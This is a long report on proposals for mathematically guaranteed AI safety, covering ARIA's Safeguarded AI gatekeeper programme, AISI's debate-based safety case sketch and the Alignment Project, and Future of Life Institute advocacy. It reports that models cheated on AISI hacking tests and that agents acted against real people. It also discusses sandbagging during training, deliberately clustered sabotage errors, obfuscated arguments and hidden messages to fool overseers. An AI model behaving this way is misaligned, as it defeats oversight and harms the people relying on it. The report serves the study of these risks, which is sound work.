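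Social effects can also make a model inaccurate. The grid model assumes that demand changes by at most 300 megawatts in a second. If thousands of car chargers later respond to the same price signal, demand could jump by more than that, and the proof would no longer apply. Ammann limits her claims to settings where the actions of many individuals average out, which wouldn't happen here because the chargers would all respond at once.

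The two sides disagree most about biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that any DNA sequence a machine makes has a risk of harmful use below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Ammann proposes overestimating the danger. A program would compare each of a virus's proteins with the proteins on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any of them could help the virus get in. It would also reject some useful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, proposes a simpler approach in which the machine makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board, and the proof shows that nobody can make it do otherwise.

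Both answers replace the original question with a narrower one, which is sensible engineering but means that the certificate covers less. Ammann's test would not catch a virus that attacks crops, and Omohundro's list depends on the biologists who compile it. Hatfield-Dodds goes further and calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can support useful guarantees. The grid controllers are a counterexample to the strongest version of that view, although only on small test networks.

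### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, formal verification took so much expert labour that engineers used it mainly for small, critical programs. One was seL4, the core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers in a project that included a helicopter with a crew. In 2026 AI systems write very large machine-checked proofs, which makes some steps of the procedure much cheaper and leaves others almost unchanged:

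| Step | Effect of AI that can write proofs |
|---|---|
| Specification | AI can draft rules and find cases they miss, but people must decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept |
| World model | AI can draft equations, but measurements must show that they fit the real grid |
| Certificate | Much cheaper to find |
| Checking | Proofs are longer, but the checker can stay small |
| Matching the proof to the machine | Almost none, because this depends on secure hardware and inspection |
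| Monitoring | Little, because the grid still needs meters and a backup controller |
| Repeating after an update | Much cheaper if the specification and model still apply |

Dickson expected AI to help with proving but thought it would greatly help with the whole procedure only once it reached superintelligence, if at all. Ammann replied that AI could soon help experts write models, much as it already helped programmers write code. Even if she is right, better software cannot supply missing measurements, such as those of how a new virus behaves in the human body.

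Using AI for the first two steps also brings a risk that the later steps do not have, because the checker will reject a faulty proof but accept a valid proof based on a faulty specification. Ammann therefore opposes fully automating the world model, in case the AI makes mistakes or deliberately misleads people, and wants human experts to be able to audit all of it.

### Whether a proof requirement is a ban

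Even if proofs were easier to produce, a proof requirement would still act as a ban on general-purpose assistants, because developers would lack the necessary specification and world model.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood settings to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. Another commenter asks whether the proposal amounts to "don't build such AIs". If it would instead limit AI to tasks that people can verify, the commenter asks what share of economically valuable work that would cover, and Ammann replies without giving a figure.

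Dalrymple and colleagues, who support guaranteed safe AI, would require guarantees only from the riskier or more capable systems. They expect costs to fall because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods. This is plausible for grid controllers, but money is not the main obstacle for chat assistants. Ammann, another supporter, argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, starting with critical infrastructure.

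Omohundro argues that an AI system that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. Ammann describes a strict version, in which the system must also prove that its solution is the only correct one. The system then cannot hide a message in its choice of answer, because it can only give that answer or decline. This could work for some engineering problems, but a request for advice about a divorce has no formal statement and no single correct answer.

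Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that a restriction to such tools would last. Ordinary software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so developers would have a strong incentive to keep using general systems. Users could also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer automatically.

A legislature could instead require proofs only where developers can realistically supply them, which may soon include some grid controllers. It would then have to decide openly whether to ban general-purpose assistants or accept weaker evidence for them.

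## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government has paid for research into whether developers could supply such proofs for AI systems that do valuable work. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in mid-2024 and plans to finish it at the end of 2027. ARIA originally aimed to put an AI system to profitable use behind a verified gatekeeper, and so help persuade the world not to deploy powerful AI without one. It has since cancelled the parts of the programme that would have built and tested a gatekeeper. The programme now concentrates on tools for writing proofs and on software security.

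### A research funder, not a regulator

Parliament created ARIA, modelled on the American defence research agency DARPA, to fund ambitious research with a high risk of failure. Lewin (2025), in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*, reports that it was founded in 2023 and that the science ministry funds it. Under the 2022 Act that set it up, ministers appoint the chair but can give ARIA directions only on grounds of national security.

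Programme directors have a lot of freedom inside ARIA. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, describes how he cancelled an £18 million award. He told two colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant, and one of them asked whether they could just stop. The chief executive agreed during a call, and Dalrymple doesn't mention any minister being involved.

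Because ARIA is independent, its programme is only limited evidence of government policy. ARIA cannot license or forbid an AI system, and funding research on proofs does not commit any minister to requiring them. In his first thesis, the 2024 document that set out the programme, Dalrymple writes that the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, does technical work that directly informs policy, whereas ARIA funds basic research that might open up new options in three to ten years. ARIA has also contributed to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the institute runs.

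ARIA's independence from AI companies came into question in September 2026, when its chair, Matt Clifford, took a job at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and planned to keep both posts. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026), the responsible government department had reviewed the conflict of interest and accepted safeguards, such as Clifford standing aside from some decisions. The chair of the Commons science committee objected, and Clifford announced his resignation within five days of starting at Anthropic. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper, but ARIA holds a commercial licence with Anthropic, and Safeguarded AI relies on frontier models, which few companies make.

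### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple's case for a gatekeeper began with the limits of testing. These are worse when users build software that calls a model repeatedly, because the model can then encounter many more situations. He wanted an upper bound on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite range of plausible starting conditions.

The gatekeeper in the first thesis is itself an AI system. It works out what another system's actions would do in one application, such as balancing an electricity grid, and ensures that the system stays within agreed limits. Developers would build it by adapting a frontier model in three ways:

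1. One version helps engineers write the world model and the safety specification, which people then audit.
2. Another searches for a proof that a controller keeps the probability of harm below the limit. It produces a certificate, and a separate program, itself formally verified, checks it.
3. A third becomes the controller. Its training turns a general model into a specialised network whose behaviour is easier to prove things about.

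If the proof fails for the main controller, a backup takes over, as in the grid example.

Dalrymple's sample specification limits the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing. This sensibly avoids blaming a controller for a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway, but it would also excuse a controller that could easily have prevented the blackout and did not. Whoever approved the specification would have to decide whether failing to help counts as harm.

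The design also accepted weaker evidence than the word "guarantee" suggests. An early version called for sound upper bounds, which are Level 9 on the verifier scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. After public feedback, Dalrymple widened the design to include Levels 7 and 8, although Level 7 does not measure what a search has missed.

### Three areas and three objections

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer a reason for thinking the idea hopeless:

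| Area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications, with a proof checker attached |
| Machine learning | A provably safe AI system would be too expensive to compete | A controller, tested in simulation, that has a proven bound and performs better than controllers without one |
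| Applications | Even if such systems existed, nobody would use them | An organisation that relies on one in its real operations |

He chose applications where scientists already understood the problem, small disturbances could not make it unpredictable, and there was an existing method to compare with. Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks met these criteria. A general-purpose chat assistant would not have met them, so even complete success would not have shown how to guarantee the safety of the most widely used AI systems.

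The machine-learning area needed special precautions because a reliable method for making AI obey any specification would also work for a harmful one. Dalrymple expected the research to make accidents rarer but misuse easier. ARIA therefore wanted to give the whole £18 million to one non-profit in Britain, with tight security and a board that would decide what to publish.

Yoshua Bengio joined the programme in August 2024 as scientific director. The first thesis already drew on his work on the danger of "rogue" AI and on training neural networks to approximate probabilities that would take too much computation to calculate exactly. He is not on ARIA's current list of the programme's team.

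### How a demonstration was meant to change policy

ARIA could not require anyone to use a gatekeeper, so the plan depended on persuasion. Dalrymple used game theory to explain how a demonstration in an area such as grid control could influence countries and companies competing to build powerful AI.

In Dalrymple's model, each competitor can race ahead, or wait and use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The choice depends on how many years of research the safe route needs and how much of unconstrained AI's economic value it yields along the way. Dalrymple thought people expected a wait of about 30 years for 3% of the value. On those terms, every competitor prefers a race to everyone waiting. If the wait is shorter but still more than about 14 years, they would all be better off if everyone waited, but each would still gain by racing ahead. At about 14 years or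 less, waiting becomes each competitor's best choice as long as the others wait too.

Dalrymple hoped that a successful programme would change expectations to 13 years and 6%. These figures are guesses, and 13 years only just meets the condition. Even then, a competitor who expects the others to race should race as well. Agreement would also require a way for rivals to check on one another, which is one reason he wanted the scaffolding to be open source. Countries could then use it to verify certificates from each other's AI systems.

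The argument also assumes that the safe approach will stay roughly competitive while the research continues, a weakness that later events exposed. If unconstrained systems improve faster than expected, waiting means giving up more each year, however good the proofs become.

### What ARIA funded

The theory work involved 22 projects, mostly at British universities. ARIA asked the project leaders to write a single dissertation-length document defining the languages in which people and AI systems would write world models, specifications and certificates. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, for example, works on supermartingale certificates, the kind of function that bounded the grid's risk of failure, and on extending them to more complicated requirements about what happens over time. ARIA's *Funded projects* directory now lists at least seven of the 22 projects as closed.

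ARIA offered £14.2 million in early 2025 for the software platform and its user interface, and expected to choose three to six teams, according to the funding call's listing on Innovate UK Business Connect. ARIA also sought social scientists to study how groups could agree on specifications and acceptable risks.

ARIA also picked nine teams to explore cyber-physical applications, in which software controls or plans something in the physical world. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced the awards in April 2025, including two to Oxford-led projects. In this first phase, the teams were to find out what users needed and draft models by hand, before the tools were ready.

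One of these teams, SAILS, studies the supply of medicines. Its leaders, who run a start-up called HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved and identified the most promising uses. ARIA reports that they are now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This is reasonable progress for a preparatory grant, but it is still far from an AI system that runs a supply chain within a proven limit on risk.

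The machine-learning area got no further than its first phase, in which ARIA paid up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

### The changes of plan

ARIA explained the first cancellation on 28 November 2025. Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit evaluator, showed the same trend. He had planned to pay a dedicated team to teach frontier models the skills a gatekeeper needs. He now expected AI companies to develop many of those skills anyway, so ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. The £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, went to the tools instead.

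Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of cyber-physical applications, in which teams would have built and deployed their systems. The nine existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and a few might get extensions. The applications area would focus on cybersecurity.

ARIA also attributed this decision to faster AI progress, which it said had ended up "falsifying the hypothesis" that developers might choose not to make high-risk models openly available. It had meant to demonstrate a way of offering AI to users that carried far less risk than a general-purpose chat service. That plan made sense while developers might still hold back high-risk models, but a gatekeeper on one company's grid controller does not stop someone from using an unguarded model to attack the grid.

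Dalrymple had become more pessimistic by then. He told the *Guardian* in January 2026 that the science needed to make AI systems reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure to use them, and that the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides. His programme was shifting in the same direction, from guaranteeing how powerful AI systems behave towards hardening the targets they might attack.

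In the spring he handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start, and he became its technical adviser. ARIA said in April 2026 that the handover came after almost three years. Ammann was still listed as programme director when ARIA announced its cybersecurity projects, but ARIA's latest team list has no director and no explanation for the absence.

In a second thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann attributes the new direction to the pace of AI progress and to her view that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The second reason did not appear in the November interview, but it matters more to anyone who wants governments to require proofs. ARIA had originally planned to create that consensus. Before it had a demonstration to show anyone, it gave up on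 achieving it in time.

### The new plan

The second thesis has two technical areas, tooling and applications. The tools are for large numbers of AI agents that write proofs in parallel. Existing proof software is designed for human users and stores its results as text files. Ammann wants a shared database that accepts a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof, and that keeps failed attempts so other agents can learn from them. She compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use.

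The precedent for the cybersecurity work is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its engineers built formally verified flight-control software, including software for a helicopter that can carry a crew, and expert attackers could not break it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026.

HACMS fits the new plan much better than it fits the old one. Its engineers proved that software, which follows exact rules, behaved as specified. A gatekeeper for a grid or a supply chain also needs an accurate model of machines, weather and customers, which HACMS did not need.

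In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann uses seL4, the operating-system core that HACMS used, to show how much work formal methods have required. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million-line program would take about 2,900. She argues that AI can remove most of this work because it is good at searching for proofs. Researchers at the Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean, used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean, then proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

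ARIA opened a £20 million call for proposals on 20 May 2026 for teams to build software ready for real use and prove its most important security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent group spends a week trying to break it, and the team spends the last week studying the results and picking a harder target. The attackers can watch the whole development process, so the test does not depend on keeping anything secret from them.

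This tests assurance better than a proof alone, because the attackers can look for what the proof leaves out. ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, a team may overlook a route of attack, and hardware or other software may not behave as assumed. A successful attack on a component with a valid proof would show which of these problems had occurred.

After the first deadline, on 1 July, ARIA chose eight projects and gave them £22 million, or 37% of the programme's budget. It had planned for three to six teams of builders and one team of attackers. The targets range from software that contains AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. The projects were due to begin on 1 September and can run until the end of November 2027, which leaves time for about eight cycles. Further teams, each eligible for £2.5 million to £3.5 million, had until 31 October to apply.

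Even complete success would not prevent most of the cost of cybercrime. ARIA estimates that 30% to 40% of that cost comes from attacks on the behaviour of software itself. The rest comes from methods such as tampering with a supplier's products or deceiving employees, and a proof about code can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

### What became of the gatekeeper idea

ARIA says it has changed its approach but not its goal. When it cancelled the machine-learning area, it wrote that its "conviction in the vision" was unchanged. Ammann keeps the monitor and the backup controller from the original design, and still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications. She hopes that working examples will change what safety researchers and standards bodies believe is achievable. This is a modest version of Dalrymple's theory of influence that does not end in an international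 agreement.

The programme's standard for success, however, has fallen. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted at least one demonstration in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Ammann now counts "credible proof points" as success, and expects others to build the most important applications after the programme ends. She has also left open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027.

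ARIA stopped before anyone had built a gatekeeper, so it never learned whether a provably safe controller could outperform an ordinary one, or whether a company would rely on it. Neither supporters nor opponents of making gatekeepers compulsory can therefore cite the programme as evidence of whether gatekeepers are practical.

The changes give some support to Zac Hatfield-Dodds's doubt that developers would accept a restriction to verifiable tools when general systems can do more. ARIA had hoped that high-risk models might stay off the open market, and it now says they have not. The cancelled second phase could have tested Hatfield-Dodds's further claim that useful guarantees are out of reach even for suitable applications.

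Dalrymple predicted that AI companies would supply the missing skills, and they have done so for proofs. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of widely used programs. They worked on the compiled code, the version that a computer runs, so their proofs also cover mistakes introduced in translating the program from its source. ARIA's call had listed proofs at this level as a goal for the field. ARIA is supposed to fund only work that is unlikely to happen without it. Anthropic's result makes the cybersecurity projects harder to justify on that basis, except where they tackle systems or properties that companies neglect.

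The prediction is less convincing for the other parts of a gatekeeper. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train models that write code and proofs, but less reason to train controllers whose behaviour is easy to verify, which was the third part of Dalrymple's design. Experiments by Žikelić and colleagues suggest that this part may matter a great deal. The programme no longer has a team dedicated to this work because the £18 million award is gone.

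## The UK AI Security Institute and its counterparts abroad

Like ARIA, the AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British public body that funds mathematical research on AI safety. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to prove properties of particular AI systems, whereas AISI's theorists study training methods. They hope to prove that if a certain kind of training goes well enough, the resulting system will nearly always give correct answers.

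AISI has not endorsed guaranteed safe AI, or a law requiring proofs, in any of its main statements on the subject. These are its 2024 article on safety cases, its 2025 research agenda, a longer version of that agenda by its alignment team, and the research priorities of its grant programme, the Alignment Project. AISI also published nearly 100 blog posts between February 2024 and October 2026, most of them about testing, and neither idea appears in their titles or summaries.

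### Testing models

When the government founded the institute in November 2023, it argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and that only governments can run tests that need very sensitive knowledge about national security. By May 2025, according to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, the institute had more than 80 automated tests of hacking ability. Its experts also probe models by hand, because automated tests often miss what a skilled attacker could get a model to do.

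These tests belong somewhere between Levels 1 and 5 on the verifier scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which is too low to put a limit on the probability of harm. They also have practical problems. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. It later disclosed that AI agents in a routine test had acted against real people and organisations.

Developers give AISI access voluntarily and do not need its approval to release a model. AISI tries to influence developers by sharing its results, informing policymakers, and turning research into standards and best practice.

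### Between experiment and formal proof

In August 2024, UK AISI wrote that researchers disagreed widely about whether formal proofs were practical. It noted that most frontier developers did not use such methods and that it was unclear whether they could scale to frontier models. It also planned a collaboration "around guaranteed safe AI", but no later title on its blog mentions such a collaboration.

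In its 2025 agenda, AISI took a middle position between experiments and full formal verification by seeking "asymptotic guarantees". These are theorems that a system is certain to have a stated property if its training has converged, meaning that more training would hardly change it. Researchers then need separate evidence that training did converge. AISI's alignment team explains that experiments on current models may be too weak to ensure safety, while "full formal verification may be too hard to realistically achieve".

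AISI is more positive about proof in *Computational Complexity Theory*, a guide for grant applicants, which states that high-assurance alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) will require formal guarantees as well as observation. This is a judgement about research, and AISI does not demand such guarantees from developers.

### Safety cases as a research tool

AISI uses safety cases partly to decide what to research. Its staff write a "sketch" of how a developer might one day argue that a system is safe. They assume results that nobody has yet, then treat each assumption as a research problem.

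The right safety argument depends on how capable the model is. For a weak model, a developer only needs to show that it could not do serious harm. In November 2024, AISI published a template for making this argument about hacking. For a stronger model, the developer needs either safeguards that would prevent serious harm or good evidence that the model would not try to cause it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is the first detailed sketch of the argument that a model would not try. It is also the first safety case sketch to rely mainly on a theory about training instead of test results.

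*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises work of this kind for taking the term "safety case" from other safety-critical industries without adopting the practice. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a product's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases tend to justify a system that already exists. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it prescribes how to train the system. But it works through only one hazard, sabotaged research. It mentions two others, malicious code and the system's own escape, but leaves them for later.

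### Debate between AI systems

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good, which fails when an answer is too complicated to judge. In debate, a proposed solution, a second AI system attacks the answer, the first defends it, and a person rules on the narrow point where the argument ends. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large piece of software. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library the company uses. A person can check that without understanding the rest of the code.

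Geoffrey Irving, now AISI's chief scientist, and two colleagues showed in 2018 how powerful debate would be with perfect debaters. A judge with limited time could settle any question that a computer could answer with limited memory, however long the computation took. ("Limited" here means growing no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question.)

Real debaters have limits too, and a dishonest one can exploit those limits. It can argue for a false claim in a hundred steps, one of them wrong, so that neither side can find the error. Its opponent may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to refute the argument. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments arose unplanned in early trials of debate.

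Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules to prevent this. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is true. The prover must then pick a step and say whether its probability is too high or too low. A prover that cannot locate the flaw in its own argument cannot reliably find a bad estimate, so it loses.

Suppose the estimator gives each of the hundred steps a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the argument fails. A valid hundred-step argument would fail too, unless the prover could show that 99% was too low. The method therefore suits only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions still hold after small changes in the probabilities. An argument from a hundred separate pieces of evidence is stable if its conclusion holds whenever most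 of them are right.

The paper proves two results:

- An honest prover can always win if it has a stable argument and can solve the subproblems.
- An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, with comparable computing effort, even if the argument is unstable.

Instability therefore makes the method less useful, but not less safe. The exception is when developers achieve stability by combining many pieces of evidence. Safety then requires that the evidence be independent, which the debate does not check. The same problem arises with two detectors that may share blind spots.

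The result also leaves open whether training can find a good estimator. The proof that one exists uses an algorithm that takes exponential time, and AISI suspects this is unavoidable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) improves on the method with a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Its guarantees hold in the worst case, not only on average. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should put learning at the centre of this research.

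### The argument in the debate sketch

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses an AI agent to do research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for a fixed period such as 12 hours, collect a paper and reset the data centre. To show that the agent will not sabotage the research, they would have to defend four claims:

| Claim | What mathematics could show | What else the developer would need |
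|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | Good debaters with realistic computing power exist | Evidence that training has converged and that the agent is not holding back |
| An agent that debates this well makes few errors | The short debate gives almost the same answers as an exhaustive one | Trials of how accurate the judges are, and evidence that arguments are stable |
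| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training limits the effect of new situations | Evidence that retraining is frequent enough and works |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | The likely number of bad actions in one run | Expert analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

Buhl and colleagues see a major gap in the lack of evidence about whether an agent is holding back during training. An agent could avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never rewards them. It would then appear fully trained while still able to hide flaws. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, that is evidence that this debater was not holding back. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to rule out such behaviour reliably.

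The second claim depends on the judges. Random mistakes should cancel out over training, but systematic ones will not. A debater could also change the meaning of a word between steps, which this form of debate does not penalise. A commenter on the alignment team's agenda asked what human error isn't systematic, if one models people in enough detail. The team replied that it would assume people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions, then look for a form of debate that reports uncertainty whenever those errors could reverse the answer.

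Experiments give mixed support. Earlier studies found that debate made judges more accurate only when the debaters had information the judges lacked. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models, all about scientific and technological discoveries. The weaker models' failure to correct their judgments is a problem for the sketch, in which a model that imitates human judges decides the debates. Developers would have to show that this model changes its judgments when a person would.

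### What a small error rate allows

The fourth claim holds only if no single decision can do much harm. Let ρ be the most harm one decision can do, k the number of decisions before the agent is next retrained, and ε the error rate that remains after training. Buhl and colleagues give a limit on the total extra harm over T decisions, compared with a perfectly aligned agent. Up to a constant factor, it is

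ρk√T + ρεT.

The first part shrinks towards zero per decision as T grows, but the second stays at ρε. An error rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable if each error wastes an afternoon, but not if one error could release a virus.

The errors may also cluster. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, or ten errors per run on average, and needs 50 bad actions to fake a convincing result. If the errors occurred at random, a run with 50 would almost never happen. But an agent that made no errors in four runs and 50 deliberate ones in the fifth would have the same average. The alignment team recognises this kind of strategic failure as the worst case for safety.

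The sketch has two defences against it. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate its actions across runs, although Buhl and colleagues accept that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. Developers would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed every debate, though a flaw that the judges consistently miss would still get through.

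Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier developer using debate or similar oversight methods in production.

### How this differs from a proof about a deployed system

The certificate for the power grid applied to one controller, and a regulator could check it with a small program. An asymptotic guarantee applies to any system whose training has reached the ideal end point. A regulator can't use a small program to check whether a particular model has reached that point, so they would have to weigh evidence about how the developer trained the model.

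The two guarantees also limit different things. The grid certificate limits the probability of a defined harm within a world model, while the debate result limits the share of incorrect answers, with human judges in place of a world model and a written specification. Correct answers can still do damage, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters can reveal information they should not.

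The closest match on the verifier scale is Level 6 or 7, where a search would cover every input if it ran forever. Level 8 has a formula that shows how much the search has left to cover. Solid evidence that a model was not holding back would serve a similar purpose.

Debate might eventually work for general-purpose systems, because nobody has to write down every harm in advance. The existing sketch, though, covers only questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements.

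### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to pay outside researchers to work on problems like these. In *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government announced more than £15 million in funding, with grants of up to £1 million. The first backers included ARIA, Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Nora Ammann, speaking for ARIA, said she hoped for partnerships on "mathematically rigorous" understanding and assurances that would complement ARIA's own programme.

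AISI quotes two of the Project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, as supporting it specifically because it seeks "provable guarantees". Lincoln says a solution must withstand optimisation pressure, and Goldwasser says AI is an attractive target for attackers. Both are reasons to want guarantees that hold in the worst case, not only on average as in prover-estimator debate.

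Several of the Project's research areas involve such guarantees. In complexity theory, AISI wants better forms of debate and ways to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. It also wants to know when it is possible to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. If detection were proved impossible in some cases, a regulator could stop accepting a clean inspection as evidence that a model has no backdoor.

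Another topic is heuristic arguments about mathematical systems. These arguments are informal, but a computer could check them. Researchers hope to use them to estimate the probability of rare failures without sampling. A reliable method based on a model's internal structure could replace much of the testing that very small failure rates require. However, it would give an estimate rather than a sound upper bound, and the estimate would depend on assumptions, such as that certain quantities are uncorrelated.

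In *Learning Theory*, AISI asks whether theory can be used to detect that training has stopped short of the best result, and how to limit what a system can do in the small share of cases where it fails. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls for experiments as well as proofs. For example, researchers could train a model to hold back and then try to detect that it is doing so. They could also test the newer forms of debate with real language models, since earlier experiments used protocols closer to the original one.

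In February 2026 new backers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute, brought the fund's total to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 successful projects are in eight countries. The fund is less than half the size of Safeguarded AI, and only part of it pays for work on mathematical guarantees because it also supports economics and cognitive science.

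AISI describes three of the grants in detail:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also advises the Alignment Project. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals.
- Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are using economic theory to design rules and incentives for AI systems.
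- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome of training easier to predict.

The Stanford project comes closest to providing the missing evidence about training, but a predictable training process can still produce an unsafe model. None of the three projects would give a regulator a certificate for a deployed system.

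When AISI announced the grants, it promised another round for summer 2026. It has since written in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Institutes in other countries

AISI works with institutes abroad mostly on testing. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US standards agency and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The two jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

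Canada's institute is more directly connected to mathematical guarantees because it has backed the Alignment Project from the start. Australia's institute has backed it since February 2026. AISI's French partner is Inria, the national research institute for digital science. The two agreed in February 2024 to collaborate on AI safety research.

Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A joint exercise in July 2025 developed ways to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The network met in Seoul in 2026 to continue work on best practice in evaluation. These activities concern testing and do not show whether member governments fund formal methods at home.

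## Advocacy by the Future of Life Institute and allied scientists

While government institutes mostly test AI models, the Future of Life Institute wants governments to forbid the most capable ones until developers can prove that people will stay in control. The idea comes from the institute's president, Max Tegmark, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who set it out in 2023. Since then the institute has not always asked for proof. It required proof in a proposal published on 5 February 2025, but not in the recommendations it published the next day for an international summit.

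### Harm made impossible

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) aims to make it impossible, not just unlikely, for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to cause certain harms. AGI has no agreed definition, but the term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The paper's main tool is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Under this scheme, a program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Necula's proofs covered simple properties, but Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to find proofs of much more demanding ones.

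They would build the same check into machines, so that AI chips would not run a program without a valid proof of safety, and DNA synthesisers and drones would need one before acting. If a terrorist group used AI to design a virus, ordered the DNA from a laboratory and tried to spread the virus by drone, the checks would block the design program, the synthesiser and the drone unless someone could prove each job safe.

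Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the systems people finally use to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify, and they admit that this part of the plan is controversial. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other software would translate those methods into ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) describes a small demonstration in which a neural network learned to add binary numbers. A program then extracted Python code from the network, and the researchers proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. The demonstration covers the whole procedure, but addition has an exact specification, unlike most of what a chatbot does.

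An AI system might turn its own knowledge into code, but Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this could require AGI, in which case the safety method would arrive only after the danger. They put more hope in AI tools that study another system's network from outside.

They compare their policy to drug approval, where a company must satisfy experts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a drug. But drug companies submit statistics from trials on a sample of patients, not proofs that a drug cannot cause harm. The comparison supports making developers produce the evidence, but not requiring mathematical certainty.

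### Whether proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach "the only path to controllable AGI". They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation its assumptions allow. Because a computer has a finite number of states, they reason, if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AGI may well find that way.

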